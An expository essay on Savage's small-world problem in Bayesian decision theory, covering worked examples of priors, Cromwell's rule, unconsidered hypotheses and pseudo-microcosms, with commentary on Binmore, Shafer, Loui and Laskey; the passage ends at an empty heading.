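# Savage's small-world problem and the hypotheses a Bayesian prior leaves out

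## States, acts, outcomes and priors

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how an agent should reason and choose when it does not know which of several possibilities is true. The agent should assign a probability to each possibility and a value to each result, update the probabilities as evidence comes in, and take the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The theory does not supply the list of possibilities. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its standard form, saw that any list a person can work with leaves out most of the world. He called a decision problem cut down to workable size a "small world", and he admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing one well. An agent can therefore reason correctly and still go wrong because its list omits the truth. Savage left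 open how the agent could discover this, and statisticians and philosophers have since proposed several answers.

### The omelet

In Savage's example, you have offered to finish making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. The sixth egg must either go into the omelet or go to waste. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

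| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

Each column is a *state*, one complete way the world might be, as far as this problem describes it. Each cell holds an *outcome*, which Savage called a "consequence" and which is what happens to you if you take a given act in a given state. An *act* is an option, and Savage represented it as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. "Break it into the bowl" is the function that assigns a six-egg omelet to *good* and no omelet to *rotten*. Two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act.

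Anyone who draws this table makes several assumptions without arguing for them. The egg is either good or rotten, never stale but edible, and one rotten egg ruins the other five. The acts don't include floating the egg in water to test it or asking when somebody bought it. The outcomes include a saucer to wash but not the time the extra step takes. Savage was aware of some of this, and said only that limiting the problem to three acts was perhaps not too great an oversimplification.

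The states in such a table must exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities, a requirement that Bradley (2015) states for decision tables in general in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. You can tell from the column headings that the states exclude one another, since no egg is both good and rotten, but not whether a state is missing. Bradley gives the example of a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella but leaves the weather out of the table, so the probability of rain never enters the decision. He adds that no real agent can list every feature of the world, so someone always has to choose which ones to include.

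One of the two complaints Savage considered about his table was that an act may not have a definite outcome in a given state. For example, if you do not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, you cannot fill in the cell for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl. Savage's remedy was to include this uncertainty in the states. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. Each act then has one outcome in each state. He thought it obvious that this remedy works in general.

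The other complaint is that one decision may lead to another. If the omelet is ruined, you have to find something else for breakfast, and the table has no place for that choice. Savage traced this problem to the list of acts. He would replace "break it into the bowl" with several plans, including one that falls back on toast and another that falls back on a nearby restaurant. The chain of decisions then becomes a single choice of a plan. Taken to its limit, this approach would require you to choose now, in every detail, a policy for the rest of your life, which Savage called ridiculous.

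Each repair works once somebody has seen the need for it. They have to realise that they are unsure about rotten eggs, or that a ruined breakfast calls for a replacement. They can't learn this from the table or from the calculation they perform on it.

That calculation is *expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the products:

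EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

The agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest. An example with invented numbers shows that the calculation can have no blank or contradiction even when the table omits a state that would change the choice. The egg is rotten with probability 0.2. A six-egg omelet is worth 10, or 9 with a saucer to wash; a five-egg omelet is worth 8, or 7 with either a saucer to wash or a good egg wasted; and no omelet is worth 0. The bowl scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, the saucer 8.6 and throwing the egg away 7.2, so the agent should use the saucer. If the table also includes the culinary question, with three chances in four that a rotten egg would merely give the omelet an off taste, an outcome worth 6, the bowl scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 = 8.9. The saucer still scores 8.6, so the agent should now use the bowl.

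As Bradley describes it, the theory only identifies which acts are rational once the agent has framed the problem and can supply the probabilities and utilities. It does not require the agent to frame the problem in a particular way.

### From prior to posterior

The probabilities in a decision table express what the agent believes, and evidence should change them. *Theory Change and Bayesian Statistical Inference* (Romeijn 2005) gives a simple example. A vet examines a herd of cows during an epidemic, and the farmer claims to have given the herd a protective drug. On average, the disease infects 40 per cent of untreated cows and 20 per cent of treated ones. The vet considers two hypotheses, *treated* and *untreated*, and begins to test cows.

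Her *prior* is the probability she gives each hypothesis before she has seen any results, here 0.5 and 0.5. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observation would have if the hypothesis were true. For one positive test it is 0.2 under *treated* and 0.4 under *untreated*. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that her whole model gives to the observation, which is the average of the likelihoods weighted by the prior: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The *posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis after the observation, and Bayes' rule gives it:

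P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E the evidence, P(H) the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(E) the marginal likelihood. After one positive test the probability of *treated* is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.3, or one third. To adopt this number as one's new degree of belief is to *condition* on the evidence. The next test starts from there. "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", as the British statistician Dennis Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, put it. In Romeijn's example the first five tests all come back positive:

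| Positive tests so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of *treated* | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Probability that the next test is positive | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The veterinarian is now 97 per cent sure that the farmer did not treat his cows. Every cow tested so far has been positive, yet she expects only about four in ten of the remaining cows to test positive. Her forecast can never rise above 0.4, however many more positives she sees, because neither hypothesis allows a higher rate. As Romeijn stresses, the observations only divide the probability between the two hypotheses she started with, so she cannot conclude anything except that the cows were treated or that they were not.

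### Why zero stays zero

Romeijn points out that the veterinarian has in effect given every other rate of contamination a prior of zero. Bayes' rule makes such a zero permanent. The prior is a factor in the numerator, so if P(H) = 0, the posterior is zero divided by P(E), which is zero however well H would have predicted the evidence. A prior of 1 is also permanent, since it leaves zero for everything else. The one exception is when the agent observes something to which its whole model gave probability zero. The formula then requires a division by zero, so there is no posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* therefore states the principle of conditioning only for evidence with an initial probability above zero.

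A series of examples in Lindley (1980), *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, uses strings of zeros and ones to show how much damage a prior probability of zero can do. A scientist is certain that each digit is the result of an independent toss of a fair coin, so he gives every other hypothesis a probability of zero. After he sees a hundred zeros in a row, his probability that the next digit is a one is still a half, and he has broken no rule of probability.

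A more flexible scientist treats the chance of a one as unknown and spreads her prior over all its possible values. Her forecasts follow the observed frequency, so after the hundred zeros she expects another zero. But after a long run of 010101..., she still gives a one a probability of about a half, even though the pattern is obvious. She can fix this with a model in which each digit depends on the one before it. That model predicts 011011011... poorly, so she needs another in which each digit depends on the previous two, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding earlier digits. At each stage, she had given zero probability density to the patterns that the next model allows.

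Lindley responded by proposing an addition to the axioms. If a quantity can take only finitely many values, each should get a probability above zero, and if it varies continuously, its probability density should be above zero everywhere. He named this *Cromwell's rule*. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, traces the name to Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Scottish church to consider that it might be wrong. The page gives the rule in its usual form, which reserves probability 1 for what logic can show to be true and probability 0 for what logic can show to be false. Lindley made the same exception for logic, so somebody who has calculated the millionth digit of π may give the other nine digits probability zero.

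An agent who obeys the rule can become almost certain of the true value as data accumulate, provided that value is on the list. Two people who obey the rule but start with very different priors can expect suitable data to bring their beliefs together.

### A hypothesis nobody has stated

The veterinarian could obey Cromwell's rule for rates of contamination because she knows the possible rates and can spread her prior over every number from 0 to 1. She cannot do this for an explanation that has not occurred to her. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the difference with a food inspector who orders dishes anonymously at a restaurant and checks each one for *Salmonella* with a test strip. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. The inspector orders five dishes,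 and all five test positive.

The probability of this result is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, if the kitchen is negligent, and one in ten billion if it is careful. If she began with even odds, by Bayes' rule her odds are now more than three million to one in favour of negligence. Then she realises that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive whether or not it was infected, and five positives out of five were certain.

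Before she had this idea, her model had no entry for contaminated strips, and so no prior or likelihood for them. A prior of zero, by contrast, is a number she could have corrected. Wenmackers and Romeijn observe that a theory outside the domain of an agent's beliefs has neither a prior nor a posterior in the model, and that the practical effect is the same as a probability of zero. Cromwell's rule is advice about distributing probability over possibilities the agent can name. She could have followed it by giving each of her two kitchens a substantial prior, and still have been certain of something false. She might add an entry for "none of the above", known as a *catch-all hypothesis*, but she would then have to decide how probable five positive strips are under it.

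The inspector did think of the strips, and the five positives prompted her to. Yet no step in Bayes' rule corresponds to that moment. The reason is plainest when the rule takes the form of odds, as in Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The marginal likelihood has cancelled out, so the data affect the posterior only through the ratio of the two likelihoods. If both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the posterior would be the same. The agent can therefore end up with the same beliefs whether both hypotheses predict the data well or both predict it badly.

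The marginal likelihood does depend on how well the list as a whole predicted the data, but it can be called too low only in comparison with something else. For the inspector, with even priors, it is about 0.00016. That is small, but data can have a very low probability even under a correct hypothesis. Any particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin has a probability below one in 10³⁰, and one such sequence has to occur.

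Lindley did not regard this as a defect. In 2000 he wrote that "the Bayesian world is a comparative world in which there are no absolutes," and he held that a statistician has grounds to reject a model only when a better one is available. Ten years earlier he had argued that one can test a small world coherently against a larger one, provided that somebody first works out what the larger one contains. This is sound advice for an agent that already has a rival hypothesis in mind, but it leaves open how an agent that can think of no other hypothesis could learn that all the ones on its list are false.

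## Savage's small worlds and the grand world

Lindley advised testing a small world against a larger one. The largest possible world, which Savage called the *grand world*, would leave nothing out, and strictly speaking his theory is about an agent who decides in that world. Its states are complete, since Savage defined a state of the world as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". He knew that nobody reasons like this, and in two passages of *The Foundations of Statistics* he tried to explain how a theory of the grand world could apply to the decisions people actually face.

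### Two proverbs

The first passage comes after the omelet example. Savage had just replaced a chain of decisions with the choice of a single plan, and he summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". He contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving later choices until they arise. Statisticians had reason to prefer the first, because they thought it short-sighted to collect data without considering how to analyse them and wanted the experimenter to settle the design and the analysis together.

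A person who always followed the "look before you leap" principle would make only one decision, choosing a policy for their whole life. Savage called this ridiculous because no human being could draw up such a policy, not because the person might later regret it. He thought nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way, even after cutting the states and acts down to the narrowest reasonable limits.

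He nevertheless took the first proverb as the subject of his book, because he thought that people who cross bridges as they come to them also look before they leap, on a smaller scale. When they reach a bridge, they set almost everything else aside and compare their options within the little problem that remains, which is a *small world*. People who follow the second proverb divide their lives into small worlds and apply the first proverb inside each one.

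Savage wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds," and he suspected that selecting them depended on judgement and experience that nobody could reduce to precise principles. He took some comfort from the fact that everyone has practice at it and people largely agree about it. Their agreement is weak evidence that they choose well, since people with the same blind spot will also agree.

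### Jones and the convertible

In the second passage, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. On the simplest analysis, nothing is uncertain and Jones only has to decide which option he would enjoy most. But the convertible is fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he manages to take the long holiday he hopes for, somewhere warm and scenic. He would not want either car if illness in the family were about to cause a financial emergency, but he would be glad to have his money in a car if he feared high inflation. Owning the convertible therefore turns out well in some states of the world and badly in others, so by Savage's definitions it is an act.

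Savage then added a second layer of uncertainty. Jones now has to choose among lottery tickets, each of which will win him the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. In this small world, a state specifies only which prize goes with each ticket, an act is the choice of a ticket, and an outcome is one of the four prizes. Even "nothing" is not strictly a definite outcome, because being without a car or extra money is worse if somebody falls ill.

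The general definitions follow from the example. A *small-world state* is a set of grand-world states. If there are two tickets, one red and one blue, "red wins the convertible and blue wins nothing" is a single small-world state. It contains grand-world states in which Jones gets his holiday and others in which he does not. The small-world states form a *partition* of the grand world, which means that every grand-world state belongs to exactly one of them. A *small-world outcome* is a grand-world act, such as owning the convertible. A *small-world act* assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state, and in doing so it also fixes what happens in every grand-world state:

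F(s) = f(σ(s))(s)

Here s is a grand-world state, σ(s) is the small-world state that contains it, f is a small-world act, and F is the corresponding grand-world act. The small-world state σ(s) determines which prize the red ticket wins, and the grand-world state s determines what that prize leads to.

The utility of a prize is then an average over everything the small world leaves out. Suppose that only three circumstances matter to Jones, with these invented probabilities and utilities:

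| Prize | Holiday, no illness (0.5) | No holiday, no illness (0.3) | Illness (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Sedan | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Thousand dollars | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

The small world includes only the last column. If the red ticket has a 0.5 probability of winning the convertible and otherwise wins nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2. If the blue ticket has a 0.7 probability of winning the thousand dollars and otherwise wins nothing, its expected utility is 0.7 × 5.0 = 3.5, so Jones should take it. Then he hears that he will probably get the time off work. The probability of a holiday without illness rises to 0.7, and that of neither holiday nor illness falls to 0.1. The convertible's utility rises to 7.6 and the red ticket's to 3.8, while the blue ticket's stays at 3.5. Jones should now switch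 to red, although the tickets, the prizes and the odds of winning have not changed.

The calculation assumes that the draw is independent of Jones's holiday and his family's health, so that each prize has the same average value whichever ticket wins it. Savage used the word *microcosm* only for a small world whose probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, and he recognised that a small world could satisfy all his postulates without being a microcosm. He also noticed that a prize of a thousand dollars is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and he proposed to let the best of these stand for the prize. This simplifies the definitions, but the outcome still depends on another decision, because Jones cannot tell what the money is worth to him until he knows its best use.

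Savage said that he spoke of the grand world "tongue in cheek", and he doubted that anybody could come close to describing a true outcome, one with no uncertainty left in it. His omelet example is therefore a small world too, because its outcomes still leave some uncertainty. A six-egg omelet is usually a good result, but not if a guest turns out to be allergic to eggs.

### Does the theory apply only in small worlds?

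The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that Savage thought so too. He begins by observing that Savage's axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with one another. But consistency is not always worth having. For example, physicists still use both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

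Binmore values consistency when the agent reaches it by a process he calls massaging. His agent, Alice, imagines every course that events might take and asks herself what probabilities her gut feelings would give her after each. Her answers will usually clash, so she adjusts them until they fit together, taking account of her confidence in each. A single prior will then yield all of them by Bayes' rule. Alice gets this prior only at the end of the process, and the rule merely saves her from remembering all her answers. Binmore models this on Savage's encounter in Paris with the economist Maurice Allais. Savage's answers to a set of choices violated his own axioms, and he revised his answers until they were consistent with the axioms.

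Alice can finish this work only if she can examine every possible future in advance. Binmore thinks this is impossible in science, where nobody can guess what possibilities later theories will introduce. He points out that nobody would blame Newton for not considering that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up.

Binmore attributes this restriction to Savage, writing that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Savage used both expressions in his first passage, but about other things. He called the choice of a lifelong policy utterly ridiculous. He called the first proverb preposterous "if carried to extremes", and in the same sentence defended it as the proper subject of his book. He also did not divide problems into small ones that the theory covers and others that it does not. In another paper, *Making decisions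 in large worlds*, Binmore associates the proverb about bridges with large worlds, where you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them. In Savage's text, however, crossing a bridge when you come to it is how you get a small world.

In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son also takes his father to have meant that the axioms lead to optimal choices only in small worlds. This fits Savage's text as long as a small world is one that an agent makes by ignoring most of the grand world. The agent can then always make one, but has to worry about whether it is a good one. Binmore's reading is instead that some problems are too large for the theory.

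Binmore's boundary between small and large worlds is hard to locate. He counts any game as a small world almost by definition, whereas Savage used chess as an example of a problem too large for anyone to think through in advance. If a small world is one in which Alice can finish her massaging, then chess is not one, and very few other problems are. If it is enough that somebody could list the possibilities in principle, then chess is a small world, but Alice's limited capacity to think, which Binmore's argument depends on, no longer matters.

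His main point does not depend on Savage's support, however. A proof that consistent preferences imply a prior does not show that the agent began with the right list of states, and Binmore adds that even in small worlds people seldom know what the right list is. He also suggests that after an event she had never considered, Alice could keep her old probabilities and give each new event a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest old event contained in the new one, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. For example, an urn holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in unknown proportion. If Alice's old list distinguished only red from not red, drawing a white ball gets a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. She then values a bet on white using a weighted average of the two. Her old beliefs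 do not determine the weights, so she has a good deal of discretion in choosing them.

### What "large world" means

Savage's grand world contains every distinction that could matter to the agent, so nothing in it can come as a surprise. Binmore's large world does contain surprises, because it includes possibilities that the agent has not thought of or has not thought through.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) uses similar terms to describe a shortage of memory. It considers a person who tries to guess which of N states is the true one but can keep track of evidence only by moving among M memory states. The world is small if N/M is small and big otherwise. In a small world, the person almost always makes the same guess as a Bayesian with unlimited memory. In a big world, it can be best never to guess some of the states. For instance, a worker who judges his own ability and a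 teammate's from their joint results might do best to act as though his own ability were certainly high and learn only about the teammate's.

Leung notes that he borrows only the terminology from Savage. His worker knows all N states from the start and gives each a positive prior probability, so even with a perfect memory the worker would have no missing hypothesis to discover. Savage defines a small world as a coarse description of the grand world, without reference to the agent's memory or imagination.

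### Small worlds as constructions

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, holds that people construct small worlds, along with their probabilities and preferences within them. Savage's definitions may instead give the impression that the grand world comes first and that a person cuts small worlds out of it. Jones, for example, may have no settled view of what the convertible is worth until he thinks about his holiday. On Shafer's account, a calculation of expected utility is an argument by analogy that compares Jones's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. It does not reveal a preference he already had. The comparison fits the lottery tickets very well. For the omelet, the argument would be that you should treat the sixth egg like a draw from a bag in which one ball in five is marked "rotten". Shafer says that such an argument may or may not be convincing, and that a different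 kind of argument is sometimes better.

Shafer was attacking the view that rationality requires everybody to maximise expected utility. Experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, but this was widely thought not to matter because the postulates concern how people ought to choose. Shafer replied that Savage's case for the postulates itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. In his introduction to the 1988 reprint of *Savage Revisited*, he credited Savage with helping to make subjective judgements of probability respectable in the 1950s and 1960s, but thought that the claim that Savage's method is the only rational one had come to hinder the use of other tools.

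Savage's book contains a partial answer. He compared his postulates to logic, which remains a standard for reasoning even though people make mistakes in it. If he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he easily reversed one of the preferences. But he admitted that he did not know how to refute someone who felt no such discomfort and would rather follow their own taste. This concession is compatible with Shafer's view that the theory is one kind of argument among others.

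Shafer's view does not make it easier to choose a small world. A gambler knows how many faces a die has, but someone who compares an open problem to a game of chance has to decide what the possibilities are, and the analogy will mislead them if they leave one out.

### Enlarging the model during deliberation

Savage's axioms apply to an agent whose beliefs already fit together across the whole grand world. The conference paper *Towards a theory of small worlds* argues that they therefore give little guidance on how to construct and revise small models. In *Defeasible Decisions*, the computer scientist Loui (2013) proposes that the agent start with a crude model and enlarge it for as long as there is time. The analysis of each model is a *defeasible* argument for a particular act, meaning that a better argument can overturn it. One argument defeats another if it takes account of everything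 the other does and something more. If each takes account of something the other omits, there may be no winner.

In his example, a traveller is choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and an economy car. His department will reimburse him for the Alfa with probability 0.4. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4. He values the economy car at 2, so he should rent the Alfa. When he also considers how his head of department will react, the Alfa's two values fall to 8 and −4, its expected utility falls to 0.8, and he should rent the economy car.

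By Savage's standards, the 10 and the −1 should already have allowed for the head of department, just as Jones's 6.4 for the convertible allows for the holiday. Mentioning the head explicitly would then change nothing. Loui says that such a reversal is impossible on Savage's view but normal on his own. This overstates Savage's confidence, because he admitted that a small world could satisfy his postulates without being a microcosm. But Loui does offer a procedure for an agent in that position, which Savage did not have.

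An agent who changes its mind in this way may be open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The traveller might accept one bet using his first model, when further thought would have led him to accept another that, combined with the first, guaranteed a loss. Loui replies that this is harmless, because nobody who had already taken the first bet would take the second. His reply answers the Dutch book objection, but it does not show that a larger model is closer to the truth. A third consideration could make the Alfa the better choice again, and the traveller may run out of time at any stage of his deliberation.

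Loui defends his approach with an imaginary telephone call from San Francisco airport to Howard Raiffa, a prominent decision theorist at Harvard. Raiffa asks for all the relevant states, events and acts. The traveller has no time to list them, so Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones, and the traveller asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could tell him to model what he stands to lose by leaving things out, but that model would also have to leave things out, and he would need another model to decide which. Or Raiffa could tell him to begin with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later. Loui thinks the second answer is the sensible one, and accepts that at some level an agent has to risk leaving out something important.

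### Searching through small models

In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) asks when an agent that works with one small model at a time will end up with the same forecasts as an agent that could use all the models. Her larger world is a set of models, and the ideal forecast is the average of their forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The agent can't compute this average because it has access to only two models at once. Laskey does not assume that the agent has any beliefs about a grand world beyond this set.

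Suppose the vet from Romeijn's example has a hundred possible infection rates to consider but can keep only two in mind. Before each test, she makes a forecast from her current rate and picks another rate at random. After the result, she multiplies each rate's prior by the probability that rate gives to all the results so far, and keeps the rate with the higher product. She never has to calculate the marginal likelihood, which would require going through all hundred rates. Laskey remarks that such a search can look like the history of a science, in that the agent keeps its current model through some poor predictions, then abandons it suddenly when it finds a better one.

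She proves that, with probability 1, the ratio between the current model's forecast and the correct model's forecast approaches 1, under the following conditions:

- The set of models is finite and contains the correct one.
- Every model has a prior probability above zero.
- The search visits every model infinitely often.
- The agent compares models on the entire record of past data.

The proof relies on each model's posterior probability converging to a limit as the data accumulate. After some point, the models with the highest limit remain more probable than all those with lower limits. The next time the search reaches one of these leading models, the agent adopts it unless it already holds another, and the agent never returns to a model with a lower limit. Any model whose limit is above zero must agree with the correct model's forecasts in the long run.

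The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and as Laskey remarks, "real forecasters cannot wait until infinity." The last condition is also demanding, since the agent has to store all its past data and apply each new model to them. She therefore studies a second procedure, in which the agent compares two models only on the data from a trial period of fixed length. This agent does not converge, because an unlucky trial can always replace its current model with a worse one, however well the current model has done. Longer trials make such mistakes rarer but also make the agent slower to abandon a bad initial model.

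Laskey considers what happens to the first procedure when the set does not contain the correct model. If the average log probability that each model assigns to the data converges over time, the agent ends up with the model with the highest average. That model may still forecast badly, but the agent will keep it because the search only compares models in the set with each other.

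## When a consistent small world gives the wrong probabilities

A single small world can also mislead an agent, even if its states cover every possibility. The agent may rank all the bets in the small world consistently, but the ranking may imply probabilities that differ from the agent's probabilities in the grand world. Savage worked this out in section 5.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*. He called the section important for a critical evaluation of the book but said casual readers could skip it.

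The problem comes from Savage's definition of probability, which starts with an agent's preferences among acts. He laid down seven postulates for these preferences and proved that if they hold, the agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, and only one assignment of probabilities fits its choices. If you would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, then by this definition you consider rain more probable.

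Savage called a small world that satisfies all seven postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*. It is a true *microcosm* only if its probabilities and utilities also match the grand world's.

### Which postulates can fail

Savage assumed that the agent's preferences satisfy the postulates in the grand world, and asked which postulates must then also hold in a small world with finitely many prizes. Some carry over because every small-world act is also a grand-world act, so the agent has already ranked it.

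| Postulate | Requirement | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can rank all acts, without cycles | Automatic |
| P2 | A preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ | Automatic |
| P3 | The agent ranks the prizes in the same order whatever event it supposes to be true, unless under that event it is indifferent among them all | Can fail |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes at stake | Can fail if there are more than two prizes |
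| P5 | The agent prefers some prize to another | Can fail |
| P6 | One can divide the states so finely that changing the prize in any one part never reverses a strict preference | Can fail |
| P7 | A technical condition that matters for acts with infinitely many outcomes | Automatic |

A small world is therefore a pseudo-microcosm if and only if it satisfies P3 to P6. Savage was encouraged to find that making a small world somewhat larger is usually enough to satisfy them. For example, adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of the states divides them finely enough for P6. But if almost any small world can be made consistent this way, consistency is weak evidence that a small world's probabilities are right.

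### The probability that bets reveal

Suppose a commuter's firm may move its office out of town, and her grand-world probability for the move is 0.5. A friend offers her bets in which the prize is a car. The car will be worth 3 units more to her than nothing if the office moves, because she will then need it every day, but only 1 unit more if the office stays. On average, it is worth 2 units more than nothing.

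A ticket that wins the car if the office moves is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her. To turn this into a probability, the friend compares it with a ticket that wins the car if a spinner, unconnected with the office, lands in a fraction x of the circle. That ticket is worth 2x to her, so she is indifferent between the two when 2x = 1.5, or x = 0.75. The friend concludes that she thinks the move is 75 per cent likely.

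Savage derived a general formula for this probability. Let h be the better of two prizes, g the worse, and B an event. E stands for an average over the grand world, using the agent's real probabilities P. A ticket that wins h if B happens and g otherwise has an expected utility of

E(h | B) P(B) + E(g | not B) P(not B) = E(g) + E(h − g | B) P(B)

E(g) is the same whichever event the agent bets on, so she ranks the bets by the remaining term. Dividing that term by E(h − g) gives a certain event the value 1:

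Q(B) = E(h − g | B) P(B) / E(h − g)

For the commuter, this is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. Q has all the properties of a probability. Its values add for mutually exclusive events, and P3 ensures that it is never negative. Since only one probability can fit the choices in a pseudo-microcosm, any other pair of unequal prizes in the same small world gives the same Q.

One can easily complete the example to satisfy every postulate. Let the prizes be nothing, the car, and a half share in the car that is worth half as much as the whole car wherever the office is. Each prize is then worth a fixed multiple of the car's value, so the office move cannot change how she ranks the prizes, and P3 holds. It also cannot make her choice between bets depend on which prize is at stake, so P4 holds. She prefers the car to nothing, which satisfies P5. A state specifies both what the firm does and where the spinner lands,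 and one can cut the circle into arcs as small as P6 requires.

Savage's own example is more abstract. The grand-world states are the points (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world distinguishes only values of x, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are zero and some multiples of a positive function h(x, y). The probability density inferred from bets at x is then the average of h along that line, divided by its average over the whole square. If h(x, y) = 1 + 4xy, the average along a line is 1 + 2x and the overall average is 2, so the density is 0.5 + x. The right half of the square then has an inferred probability of 0.625, although its true probability is 0.5. The two probabilities agree for every event only if the average of h is the same along every line, which Savage said would not typically be the case.

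### Where the error appears

The commuter's choices among these bets are nevertheless correct. Savage proved, to his mild surprise, that in any pseudo-microcosm the average value of a prize can serve as its utility, provided that Q supplies the probabilities:

E(act) = Σ U(prize) × Q(the act yields that prize)

Here U(prize) is the prize's average value in the grand world. Suppose she can have either the ticket on the move or a half share in the car outright. In the grand world, the ticket is worth 1.5 and the half share 1. The small-world calculation gives the same values, with the ticket worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she used her real probability of 0.5 in this calculation, the ticket would also come out at 1 and she would wrongly be indifferent. In the small world, the car is worth 2 wherever the office is, and the inflated probability compensates for this.

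The compensation works only for these prizes. Suppose a cash bet gains her 1 unit if the office moves and loses her 2 if it stays, and money is equally useful to her either way. With her real probability of 0.5, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. With the 0.75 from the car bets, it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so she would accept a bet that she should refuse. A colleague who used her 75 per cent to decide whether to sell his house would also be relying on a number that reflects her need for a car.

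New evidence reduces this kind of error gradually. Suppose she hears a rumour that is four times as likely if the office is going to move as if it isn't, and that has no other bearing on the value of a car. The rumour raises her real odds from 1:1 to 4:1, and the odds derived from the car bets from 3:1 to 12:1. The derived odds are still three times her real odds, but enough evidence will bring both probabilities close to the truth.

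Evidence cannot correct the error if Q gives an event a probability of zero. Suppose that the commuter could not sell or lend the car, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that a doctor will forbid her to drive. The car would then be worth nothing to her, so a ticket that wins it in that event is worthless, and Q gives the event a probability of zero. This does not violate P3, which allows for events under which the agent is indifferent among all the prizes. If she took Q as her prior, Bayes' rule would keep that probability at zero, although she had never thought the event impossible.

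### Why consistency does not expose it

Somebody who really thought the move 75 per cent likely, and for whom the car was worth 2 in either case, would make exactly the same choices as the commuter in this small world. So would many other people. Each row below gives the same two products, 1.5 for the ticket on the move and 0.5 for the ticket on staying:

| Probability of the move | Value of the car if the office moves | Value of the car if it stays |
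|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2/3 |

Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the same is true of every agent that satisfies Savage's postulates. If probabilities p fit the agent's choices, so do any other probabilities q, provided that both are above zero in every state and the utility of each outcome in each state is multiplied by p/q for that state. The products of probability and utility do not change, so neither do the choices. One could therefore give all such agents the same prior, even though they behave differently.

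Baccelli adds that choices do not even show which states an agent considers possible, because a state with probability zero has the same effect on choices as a state in which every outcome has the same utility. He also argues that stricter postulates of the same kind would not solve the problem. Savage's theorem gives a single probability only on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and preferences among acts cannot confirm that assumption. These preferences do reveal a good deal about utility, since multiplying all the utilities within a state by the same positive number changes neither their order nor the relative size of the gaps between them.

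A violation of the postulates can still be a useful warning. Suppose the friend adds a cash prize worth 2 units whether or not the office moves. The commuter will prefer the car to the cash if the office moves and the cash to the car if it stays, which violates P3. But the friend found this violation by enlarging the small world, and had to choose a suitable prize. If the friend had added a second car instead, there would have been no violation to find, because that car's value would also depend on the move.

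### Savage's condition

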